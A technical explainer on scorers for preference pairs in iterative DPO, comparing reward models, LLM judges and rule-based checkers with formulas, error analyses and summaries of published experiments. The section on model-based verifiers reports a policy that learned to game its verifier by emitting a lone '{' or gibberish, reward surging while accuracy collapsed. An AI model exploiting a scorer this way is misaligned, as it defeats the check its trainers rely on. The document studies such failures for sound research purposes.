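# Choosing a Scorer for Preference Pairs in Iterative DPO: Reward Models, LLM Judges and Deterministic Checkers

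## What the scorer does in a round of iterative DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt, a better answer (the chosen one) and a worse answer (the rejected one), and training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, whereas RLHF first fits a separate model of human preferences and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model against it.

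In its original form, DPO trains a language model once, on a fixed set of comparisons made by people. Iterative DPO repeats the training in rounds. In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts, a scorer ranks the answers to each prompt, and the model trains on new pairs, each made of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Once these rounds begin, the scorer is the only source of information about which answers are good. It may be a reward model (a neural network that gives each answer a number), an LLM judge (a language model instructed to grade or compare answers) or a checker (a deterministic program, such as a unit test).

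### One round with four candidates

Suppose the prompt is "A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:15. How long is the journey?" The correct answer is 2 hours 25 minutes. The language model in training, usually called the policy, produces four candidates. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Reward model | LLM judge (1 to 5) | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short working, 2 h 25 min | 1.9 | 5 | pass |
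| B: long explanation, 2 h 25 min | 2.3 | 4 | pass |
| C: fluent working, 2 h 35 min | 1.1 | 2 | fail |
| D: no working, 3 h 25 min | −0.8 | 1 | fail |

With the reward model as scorer, the round goes like this:

1. The policy samples K answers to the prompt, with enough randomness for them to differ. K is 4 here; the iterative DPO runs in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) used 8.
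2. The reward model reads each candidate with the prompt and returns a number.
3. A pair builder, usually a few lines of code, turns the numbers into a pair. Under the common rule of best against worst, B becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one. The difference between their scores, 3.1, is the margin.
4. The policy trains with DPO on this pair and on the pairs from all the other prompts.
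5. The updated policy answers the next batch of prompts, and a new round begins.

The policy does not train on candidates A or C. If the reward model had scored C highest, the policy would have trained towards a wrong answer, and no later step in the round would have caught the mistake.

### What DPO keeps of a score

For one pair, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

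Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The policy, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen language model that serves as the starting point, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The log-ratio $h(y)$ is positive when the policy gives $y$ a higher probability than the reference does, and negative when it gives a lower one. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training ties the policy to the reference, with a smaller $\beta$ letting the policy drift further. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, searched over values from 0.01 to 0.1.

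The formula comes from the objective of RLHF, which is to earn a high average reward while paying a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. That problem has a known solution. The best policy gives each answer its reference probability times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a normalizing constant $Z(x)$, where $r$ is the reward. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

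Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two rewards. The term $Z(x)$ is practically impossible to compute, but it cancels in the subtraction because it is the same for both answers. The remaining expression depends only on the probabilities that two language models assign to the answers, and fitting it to the preference labels gives the loss above.

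No score from the reward model appears anywhere in the loss. Its gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, shows where the strength of each update comes from:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\beta h(y_l) - \beta h(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta h(y_w) - \nabla_\theta h(y_l)\big]$$

The quantity $\beta h(y)$ is called the policy's implicit reward for an answer. The term in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference on these two answers.

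If the reference is a copy of the policy at the start of the round, both log-ratios begin at zero and every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, whether the scorer separated the answers by 3.1 or by 0.01. Suppose that later in the round, with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 5 and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 5. The weight is then $\sigma(-1)$, about 0.27, so the pair has less effect on the update. If both had moved the other way, the weight would be 0.73.

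The scale of the scores therefore does not matter in DPO. Multiplying every number in the reward-model column by a hundred would leave B above D and would not change the training. Scale does matter in some other training methods. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used one reward model for both DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer with the average of its group. Their version of GRPO used the raw scores as rewards, so the size of the gaps mattered, while DPO used only the ranking.

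Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, regard this as a loss of useful information, since DPO treats a pair with one toxic and one harmless answer the same as a pair with one slightly clumsy and one smooth answer. Their version subtracts an offset inside $\sigma$ that grows with the margin between the scores, so the policy must separate the two answers more when their scores are further apart. When they steered GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews, the offset version produced most of the best trade-offs between high reward and small drift from the starting model. In plain DPO, the margin matters only if the pair builder uses it, for example to discard near-ties. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that pairs with small margins train poorly.

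If the scorer gets the order wrong, the bracket changes sign and the update pushes the policy towards the worse answer. The weight can make this worse. If other pairs have already taught the policy the right preference, that preference contradicts the swapped pair's label, so the pair gets a weight above 0.5, just as a correctly labelled pair would if the policy still ranked it wrongly.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, measured how much damage a scorer's errors can do. They trained a policy of 2.8 billion parameters for three rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human opinion both to label the data and to grade the results. They flipped a share of the labels used to train the loop's own scorer. With no flips, the final policy won 72.7% of comparisons on average against two sets of opponents.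 It won 54.4% with 30% of the labels flipped, and 11.3% with 45% flipped. In the last case the policy got worse with every round and finished below one-pass DPO on the same noisy labels, which won 37.6%. These results show that repetition can compound a bad scorer's errors, but they do not establish what share of misordered pairs a loop can tolerate, because the flips were made in the scorer's training labels rather than in the pairs it ordered.

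### Offline, iterative and online DPO

The three variants differ in how often they refresh the model that produces the answers. Offline DPO never refreshes it, since all the answers exist before training starts. Iterative DPO refreshes it once a round, after many updates. Fully online DPO refreshes it after every update, so each answer comes from the current policy. Answers from the current policy, or from a very recent copy of it, are called on-policy.

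Lanchantin and colleagues varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses, from one (online) to infinity (offline), while keeping the scorer the same. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 47.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems before training and 53.7% after offline DPO. Refreshing every 100 updates gave 58.9% and refreshing after every update gave 58.7%, a difference well within the standard error. For open-ended instructions, intervals of 5 and 10 updates also came close to fully online training, though an interval of 100 was unstable with the settings they used. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from refreshing at all, and training in rounds need not perform much worse than fully online training.

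Old answers become less useful as the policy becomes less likely to write them. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, cite an earlier RLHF run in which the trained policy's answers were, on average, more than $e^{25}$ times as likely under that policy as under the initial model. Comparisons between answers the policy no longer writes provide little information about the ones it writes now. Training longer on the same pairs doesn't help much either. Liu and colleagues found no significant gain after the first pass over their first-round pairs, but results kept improving when they sampled and scored new answers.

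Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of the gain comes from fresh samples. Zhang and colleagues argue that part of it comes from the separate scorer. In their experiments, a reward model was better than a DPO policy trained on the same data at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 candidates. Giving the reward model's preference probabilities to an offline learner, with no new sampling, closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. If these results hold more widely, the scorer's quality matters even more than the usual account of the loop implies.

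New answers arrive without preference labels, and people cannot label them fast enough. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, ran online DPO with batches of 128 and a language model as judge. Their online run overtook the offline one after about 4,000 updates, by which point the judge had compared roughly half a million pairs. Human annotators would have had to label each batch before the next update could begin. On a summarization task, human raters preferred the finished online policy's answer in 63.7% of comparisons and the offline policy's in 7.7%, with the rest ties. This comparison does not isolate the effect of online training, because the offline run learned from older human labels and the online run from the judge's.

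A method that refreshes the sampler can either update the reference model too or leave it fixed. Liu and colleagues reset it each round to the latest checkpoint. *BPO* (2024) argues for the same principle, that training should keep the policy close to whichever model produced the samples. When Lanchantin and colleagues left the reference fixed in online training on mathematics, the length of the policy's answers collapsed.

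### The three kinds of scorer

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a real number. Its developers train it on many pairs of answers, using human preference labels or substitutes for them, to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. If candidate A scores 1.9 and candidate B scores 2.3, we can conclude only that the model ranks B above A.

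An LLM judge returns text, either a grade for one answer (pointwise judging) or a verdict on which of two answers is better (pairwise judging). It relies on a capable model to assess the answers under written instructions, so editing the instructions can change the standard. When Guo and colleagues told their judge to prefer shorter answers, without retraining it, the policy's average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40.

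A checker tests the answer against a reference answer, a set of unit tests or a format specification, all fixed in advance, and returns pass or fail. In the train example it passes A and B and fails C and D, so it gives no reason to prefer A to B. Lanchantin and colleagues pair a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skip any prompt whose candidates all pass or all fail.

### The benchmarks, and who grades them

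AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare the policy's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Preview, and reports the policy's win rate. LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so most papers also report a length-controlled win rate. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the benchmark fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the question, the model and the difference in length, then estimates the win rate with the effect of length removed. This raises the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between models' answers, to 0.98. After three rounds of iterative DPO with no length penalty, for example, Liu and colleagues' policy wrote answers about three times as long as GPT-4's, and length control lowered its win rate from 57.6% to 45.5%.

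Arena-Hard gives the policy 500 difficult user queries, and an LLM judge again grades the answers. A program can grade IFEval because its prompts contain instructions that can be verified automatically, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. FollowBench adds constraints to an instruction one at a time to find where the policy stops following them, and it grades with both rules and an LLM judge. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems with reference answers. RewardBench tests scorers instead of policies. It measures how often a scorer picks the known better answer from each pair, with the pairs sorted into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 44.3% of the hard chat pairs when it was only prompted to choose, while a reward model they trained from the same network was right on 65.1%.

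AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard can bias a comparison of scorers when the judge in the training loop is the same model as the benchmark's judge, or a close relative. A policy can then raise its benchmark score by fitting preferences the two judges share, even if its answers are no better. Reward models can cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues used one trained on GPT-4's rankings, then had GPT-4 grade the policy, which reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with reference answers, the same policy scored 65.8%, down from the base model's 72.0%. The fall may have other causes, such as a lack of mathematics among the training prompts, but it could not be detected from the judge-graded win rate.

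Changing the benchmark's judge can also change the size of a result considerably. Lanchantin and colleagues graded the same online DPO policy on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges. The length-controlled win rate rose from 27.3% to 83.1% with GPT-4 Preview as the judge, and from 32.0% to 62.8% with GPT-4o, so the first gain was nearly twice the second. As a precaution, Guo and colleagues trained with one judge, PaLM 2-L, and evaluated with another, Gemini Pro, before using human raters. Both models come from Google, so the human ratings are the stronger evidence.

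## Scoring with a deterministic checker

A checker applies one fixed test to every candidate, so a wrong answer doesn't score higher for being fluent. But checkers only work when someone can write such a test, which rules out most open-ended requests.

### Matching a final answer to a reference

For mathematics, the checker compares the candidate's final answer with a reference. Comparing the two as strings soon goes wrong, because "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number. Math-Verify, an open-source program from the company Hugging Face, converts both to mathematical expressions first. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, carries a copy of the program's documentation, which divides the work into three steps:

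1. **Extraction.** The program searches the candidate's text with a series of patterns, from the most specific answer formats to the loosest. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first.
2. **Parsing.** It converts the match into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. If the conversion fails, it moves on to the next match.
3. **Comparison.** It compares the result with the reference answer and returns pass or fail.

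The quality of the matcher affects the scores. Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models ever submitted to its public leaderboard with Math-Verify because it considered the earlier mathematics scoring broken (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can make errors on non-standard formatting and on problems with several answers, and that parsing can alter the reference answer. Rule-based programs can also struggle to match equal quantities in different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). In the train example, a checker might therefore reject a candidate's correct answer of "145 minutes".

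The pair builder can draw one passing and one failing response at random. It can also produce several pairs per prompt by going down the lists of passing and failing responses in parallel, restarting the shorter list when it runs out.

### Running unit tests

A unit test is a short program that runs code on a known input and checks the result. The loop extracts the code from the candidate, runs it with the tests in an isolated environment, and passes the candidate only if every test succeeds.

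SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects, shows how this works on a larger codebase. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes once the reported problem is fixed. The other passes before and after the fix, and catches repairs that break something else. The model gets the problem report and the code but not the tests.

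Pairing works as it does for mathematics, with a program that passes every test as the chosen answer and a failing one as the rejected answer. Ranking programs by the share of tests they pass could give pairs even on prompts that no candidate solves, but the chosen program in those pairs would still be broken. The test environment also has to stay fixed. In the original SWE-bench, some tests failed only because of the operating system or Python version, and such a failure turns a correct program into a rejected answer.

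### Testing format constraints with generated code

A programmer can write a function that checks for "fewer than 20 characters" in a minute, but a training set needs thousands of different constraints. AutoIF, the method that Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, introduced, gets a language model to write the functions:

1. The developers write a small set of instructions with one constraint each, and the language model rewrites them into many more.
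2. For every instruction, the model writes several verification functions in Python, along with several test cases.
3. AutoIF runs every function on every test case. A function survives if it compiles and gets more than half of the test cases right. A test case survives if more than half of the functions handle it correctly.
4. The model translates each surviving function back into an instruction. A second model, which classifies whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, compares this with the original, and AutoIF discards the contradictions.
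5. AutoIF attaches the instructions to real user queries. The language model grades how well each combination fits, from 1 to 10, and AutoIF drops anything below 8. This removes requests such as a news article of no more than two words.

Each instruction can keep several checking functions, so a candidate answer gets a pass rate instead of a single verdict. In the offline version, the chosen answer passes more than half of the functions, the rejected answer passes none, and answers in between are not used. In the online version, the policy samples several answers to each prompt, which are then chosen or rejected by their average pass rate.

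The same model writes the functions and the test cases, so if most of its samples misread an instruction in the same way, the majority vote in step 3 keeps the misreading. Back-translation may catch some of these cases.

The best AutoIF policies scored 88.0% (from Qwen2-72B) and 90.4% (from LLaMA3-70B) on IFEval's looser measure. IFEval tests the same kind of code-checkable constraint that AutoIF trains on. FollowBench also has constraints that need a judge, so the gains of over 5% there are better evidence of a general improvement. No short function can check for "Shakespearean style", so some methods combine code and a judge in one checklist.

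### How many prompts give a pair

Suppose the policy passes the check on a given prompt with probability $p$, and the $K$ samples are independent. All of them pass with probability $p^K$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. Neither case gives a pair, so the prompt is usable with probability

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

| Pass probability $p$ | $K = 8$ | $K = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
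| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Prompts of medium difficulty are therefore the most likely to contribute pairs to training. With eight candidates, a prompt that the policy solves half the time is almost three times as likely to contribute a pair as one it solves 5% of the time. The difference is larger if the builder pairs every pass with every fail. The expected number of pairs is then $K(K-1)p(1-p)$, which for eight candidates is 14 at $p = 0.5$ and 2.7 at $p = 0.05$.

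Losing the easiest prompts does little harm, since the policy already solves them. Losing the hardest ones matters more, because they contain what the policy has yet to learn. Sampling more candidates recovers some of them. The yield also changes from round to round. As the policy improves, easy prompts stop producing pairs, and some that were too hard start producing them.

### Two loops built on answer matching

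*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that iterative DPO with a checker can improve reasoning. Earlier iterative methods had done well on general instructions but had achieved little on reasoning. The policy was Llama-2-70B-Chat, now a very weak model, so the experiment is valuable for its design.

On GSM8K, the policy wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems in every round. A solution scored 1 if its final answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The builder formed 10 pairs per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs a round. If all 30 were wrong, the human-written solution from the dataset served as the chosen answer, so the hardest problems stayed in training.

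The loss was DPO plus a second term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen answer in tokens, and $\alpha$, set to 1 in the experiments, weights the second term. DPO alone requires only that the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities grow, which can happen while both answers become less likely, as it did on GSM8K. One round of plain DPO raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8%, while the combined loss raised it to 73.1% with the same pairs.

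Further rounds with the combined loss gave 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. To test whether the later gains came only from having more pairs, Pang and colleagues ran a single round with twice as many pairs. It reached 74.8%, less than two ordinary rounds did, so refreshing the candidates helped.

In their runs on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the yield of pairs fell as the policy improved. It went from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because for many questions the policy no longer produced any wrong answers. At 20 pairs per question, the pairs came from roughly 1,000 of the 7,700 training questions in the first round and 250 in the third. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the candidates more varied, did not prevent the fall. Accuracy still rose, from 77.8% to 84.8% in the first round, then to 86.2% in the second and 86.7%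 in the third.

Raising the temperature in later rounds seemed to help DPO-VP (VP stands for "verifiable pairs"), which Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. They used 8,000 of the harder problems in the MATH training set and paired right answers with wrong ones for six rounds. The temperature was 0.7 for the first three rounds, 1.0 for the next two and 1.2 for the last. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% after three rounds. After six, it was 48.2% with the rising temperature and 46.2% with the temperature fixed at 0.7. A seventh round lowered accuracy in both cases.

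The starting model averaged 32.0%. Four reinforcement-learning runs from the same model, also with checkable rewards, finished between 43.7% and 48.7%, and Tu and colleagues conclude that iterative DPO can match reinforcement learning with much less computation. The averages support that claim only moderately, because two of the five benchmarks are competition exams with 40 and 30 problems, where one more correct answer raises the score by 2.5 or 3.3 points. On the much larger MATH500, DPO-VP scored 74.8%, while the four reinforcement-learning runs scored between 76.2% and 80.4%.

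### How errors enter the pairs

Let $a$ be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and $b$ the false-fail rate, the share of right answers that it refuses. From here on, $p$ is the probability that a candidate is actually right. The shares of mistakes among the accepted and the refused answers are

$$u = \frac{(1-p)\,a}{(1-p)\,a + p\,(1-b)}, \qquad v = \frac{p\,b}{p\,b + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

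where $u$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong and $v$ the share of refused answers that are right.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong and the share of rejected answers that are right can both be far larger than the checker's error rates. Suppose a checker has a 5% false-pass rate and no false fails. Given 1,000 candidates for a hard prompt with $p = 0.1$, it accepts the 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 31% of accepted answers are wrong. If a checker instead has a 10% false-fail rate and no false passes, then given 1,000 candidates for an easy prompt with $p = 0.9$, it rejects the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones, so about 47% of rejected answers are right.

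Neither case puts a wrong answer above a right one. In the first, the spoiled pairs contain two wrong answers, and in the second they contain two right ones. Such pairs are uninformative, because their labels say nothing about correctness. An inverted pair, with a wrong answer chosen and a right one rejected, needs a false pass and a false fail on the same prompt. With both error rates present at once ($a = 5\%$, $b = 10\%$), and one accepted and one refused answer drawn at random, the pairs divide as follows:

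| $p$ | Correctly ordered | Both right | Both wrong | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 0.8% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 9.0% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 51% | 48% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The ratio of inverted to correctly ordered pairs is $ab/[(1-a)(1-b)]$, about 1 to 170 here, and does not depend on $p$. So a checker with modest error rates rarely trains the policy to prefer a wrong answer to a right one, but on very easy and very hard prompts it wastes a large share of the pairs.

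Checker errors also create pairs from prompts that should have been dropped. If all eight candidates are right, a 10% false-fail rate still produces a pair 57% of the time, and both answers in that pair are right. If all eight are wrong, a 5% false-pass rate produces a pair 34% of the time.

DPO gives an uninformative pair as much weight as any other. A checker's mistakes tend to follow a pattern, so the updates from these pairs are less likely to cancel out than if the mistakes were random. A matcher that rejects "45°" when the reference is $\pi/4$ will do so every time, and the policy will learn to answer in radians. That habit is harmless, but a consistent false pass teaches the policy to repeat whatever made the wrong answer pass.

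### Measured errors in mathematics checkers

Huang and colleagues had several models answer 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o then labelled the answers as right or wrong against the references. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.93). The table gives the false-fail rates of three matchers on answers from one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table also covers a fifth dataset of general science questions.

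| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The 10% in the worked example is thus realistic for mathematics but far too optimistic for science. Stronger models also had more false fails than weaker ones, because they solved harder problems whose answers take more varied forms. As the policy improves in an iterative loop, $p$ and $b$ can therefore both rise, and each increase raises the share of correct answers among those the checker marks wrong.

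False passes looked rare. At least 98% of the answers that any of the matchers accepted were right, and usually more than 99%. But this figure is the precision, which depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If 80% of the Skywork-OR1 answers were right, Math-Verify's precision of 98.8% there would imply a false-pass rate of about 4%. At that rate, about 30% of accepted answers would be wrong on prompts with $p = 0.1$. Mistakes in GPT-4o's labels could account for much of the 1.2% of accepted answers that were labelled wrong, so the true false-pass rate may be lower. A team training a weak policy would still benefit from measuring false passes on its own candidates.

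One remedy for false fails is to have a language model compare each answer the checker rejects with the reference answer and accept it if they match. This model is called a model-based verifier, and is essentially an LLM judge with the correct answer in its prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this approach with GRPO, not DPO, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. Training with Math-Verify alone gave an average score of 55.0% on six benchmarks. Adding an off-the-shelf verifier with 1.5 billion parameters raised the average to 57.3% and increased training time by about a quarter.

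They then fine-tuned that small verifier on labelled examples. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, up from 49%, but it became a worse scorer. After about 450 training iterations, the policy had learned to submit a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The policy's reward surged as its accuracy collapsed, and the best checkpoint of the run reached only 55.6% accuracy.

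In a separate probe with deliberately bad answers, the fine-tuned verifier accepted empty symbols such as "{" 29.5% of the time, and the original accepted them 23.6% of the time. xVerify-3B, a verifier that returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning first, accepted them 0.2% of the time, and the policy found no exploit when the team trained with this verifier. The same problem could arise in iterative DPO, since an accepted "{" can become a chosen answer, and the next round's policy will then produce more of them. It is an open question how quickly this would happen.

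*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with deterministic and model-based verifiers and concludes that a strong model-based verifier becomes highly important when answers are harder to verify. A model-based verifier helps less when most answers are plain numbers, because a deterministic checker wrongly rejects fewer correct ones.

### Measured errors in unit tests

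In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of them. Tests for 35.5% of the problems required implementation details that the description did not mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation` by name, so any repair that used another name failed. Tests for a further 18.8% checked behaviour that the description did not ask for. In one case, the original change had fixed three bugs, but the description given to the model covered only one.

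The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which the model often failed. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the problems outside the audit may also have flaws. The audit counted flawed problems rather than misjudged answers, so its figures cannot serve as $b$ in the formulas above.

In a DPO loop, most tests of this kind would only reduce the number of usable pairs, because every candidate fails. An occasional pass is a bigger problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter that appears in the project's release notes but not in the task. A pair built from that pass would reward the policy for remembering the project, and the rejected answer might be an equally good repair.

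Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, looked for tests that let incomplete repairs pass. Its AI-assisted review found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks, while human reviewers put the figure at 9.4%. The two estimates differ by more than a factor of two, which suggests that false passes in code are hard to spot even for people looking for them.

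### What a pass leaves unseen

An answer matcher checks only the final result. On the train problem, a candidate answer could count 14:50 to 17:00 as 2 hours 20 minutes and 17:00 to 17:15 as 5 minutes, and still reach the correct total of 2 hours 25 minutes. The matcher would accept this answer, and DPO would raise the probability of the whole text, including both mistakes.

Multiple-choice questions make lucky passes common. If the policy works out the answer to a four-option question half the time and guesses at random otherwise, it passes 62.5% of the time, and a fifth of its passes are luck. If it guesses every time, $p$ is 0.25, and eight candidates give a pair with probability 0.90. The tilt towards middling difficulty therefore favours questions on which the policy is only guessing. Pang and colleagues recognised this source of noise in their ARC runs and considered the method robust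 to it because accuracy kept rising. But the ARC test questions are also multiple-choice, and the test score counts only the final option, so accuracy could have risen without any improvement in reasoning.

The checker also doesn't score style or completeness, so in the train example the builder is as likely to choose the terse candidate A as candidate B, which includes an explanation. Because the verdict doesn't reward explanations, training with a checker can make answers shorter.

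Constraint functions have the narrowest scope of all. For example, "Yes." satisfies a 20-character limit whatever the question was. AutoIF grades instructions and queries while assembling its training set, but in its online rounds the functions alone determine which answer is chosen.

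## Scoring with a learned reward model

A reward model can score an answer to almost any request, including a letter of condolence, whose quality no short program can test. But its mistakes depend on what its training examples contained, so they are harder to predict than a checker's.

### Training on comparisons

Each training example has a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. The labels come from human annotators, a language model or a known correct answer. As Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative Reward Models*, developers usually start with a language model that already follows instructions and add a linear layer to its final internal representation. This layer, the scalar head, outputs one number $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$.

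The Bradley-Terry model turns two such numbers into the probability that one answer beats the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled outcome:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the train example, the reward model gave candidate B a score of 2.3 and candidate A a score of 1.9. The gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance that an annotator prefers B. The loss is 0.51 if the annotator preferred B and 0.91 if the annotator preferred A. Each update raises the preferred candidate's score relative to the other's, and the gradient with respect to the gap is equal in size to the probability the model had given to the opposite preference. The DPO loss has the same form, with the policy's implicit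 reward in place of $r$.

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score on one prompt would not change it. Answers to two different prompts can therefore both score 1.9 without being equally good, and the pair builder should compare candidates only within a prompt. The score also averages over annotators who disagree. If half of them like long explanations and half dislike them, the best-fitting score does not depend on length.

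### Ranking K candidates

A reward model scores each candidate in one forward pass, a single run through the network that generates no text, so ranking K candidates takes K passes. Eight candidates need eight passes, whereas comparing every pair would need 28 comparisons.

A reward model's scores are real numbers, so two candidates almost never tie and nearly every prompt yields a pair, including prompts a checker drops because all the candidates pass or all fail. This is useful for open-ended requests, where one of eight mediocre essays is probably still better than the rest. But when the candidates are equally good, the preference is arbitrary.

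One part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well reward models handle equally good answers, using questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. Results for one family of reward models ranged from 34.0 for a network of 0.6 billion parameters to 81.2 for one of 8 billion. Even a perfect result would not stop a DPO loop from training on preferences between equally good answers, because if all the candidates name a correct colour, the pair builder still ranks them, however small the spread in their scores.

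### Benchmark accuracy and the value of the pairs

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. For each prompt, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, except on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow.

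Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it does at best-of-N selection. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven standard benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' scores and the quality of their picks. This is encouraging for DPO, because the chosen answer in a preference pair is also selected by picking the top candidate, but the experiment didn't test the choice of the rejected answer.

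Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Very weak reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model than the policy or trained on a different set of prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. They recommend using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train one's own base model, instead of downloading that reward model.

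The most direct evidence for DPO comes from an older study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used each of nine reward models to label pairs for one round of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every reward model scored the same 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Its top-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer of random rank became the rejected one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes comparing the resulting policies.

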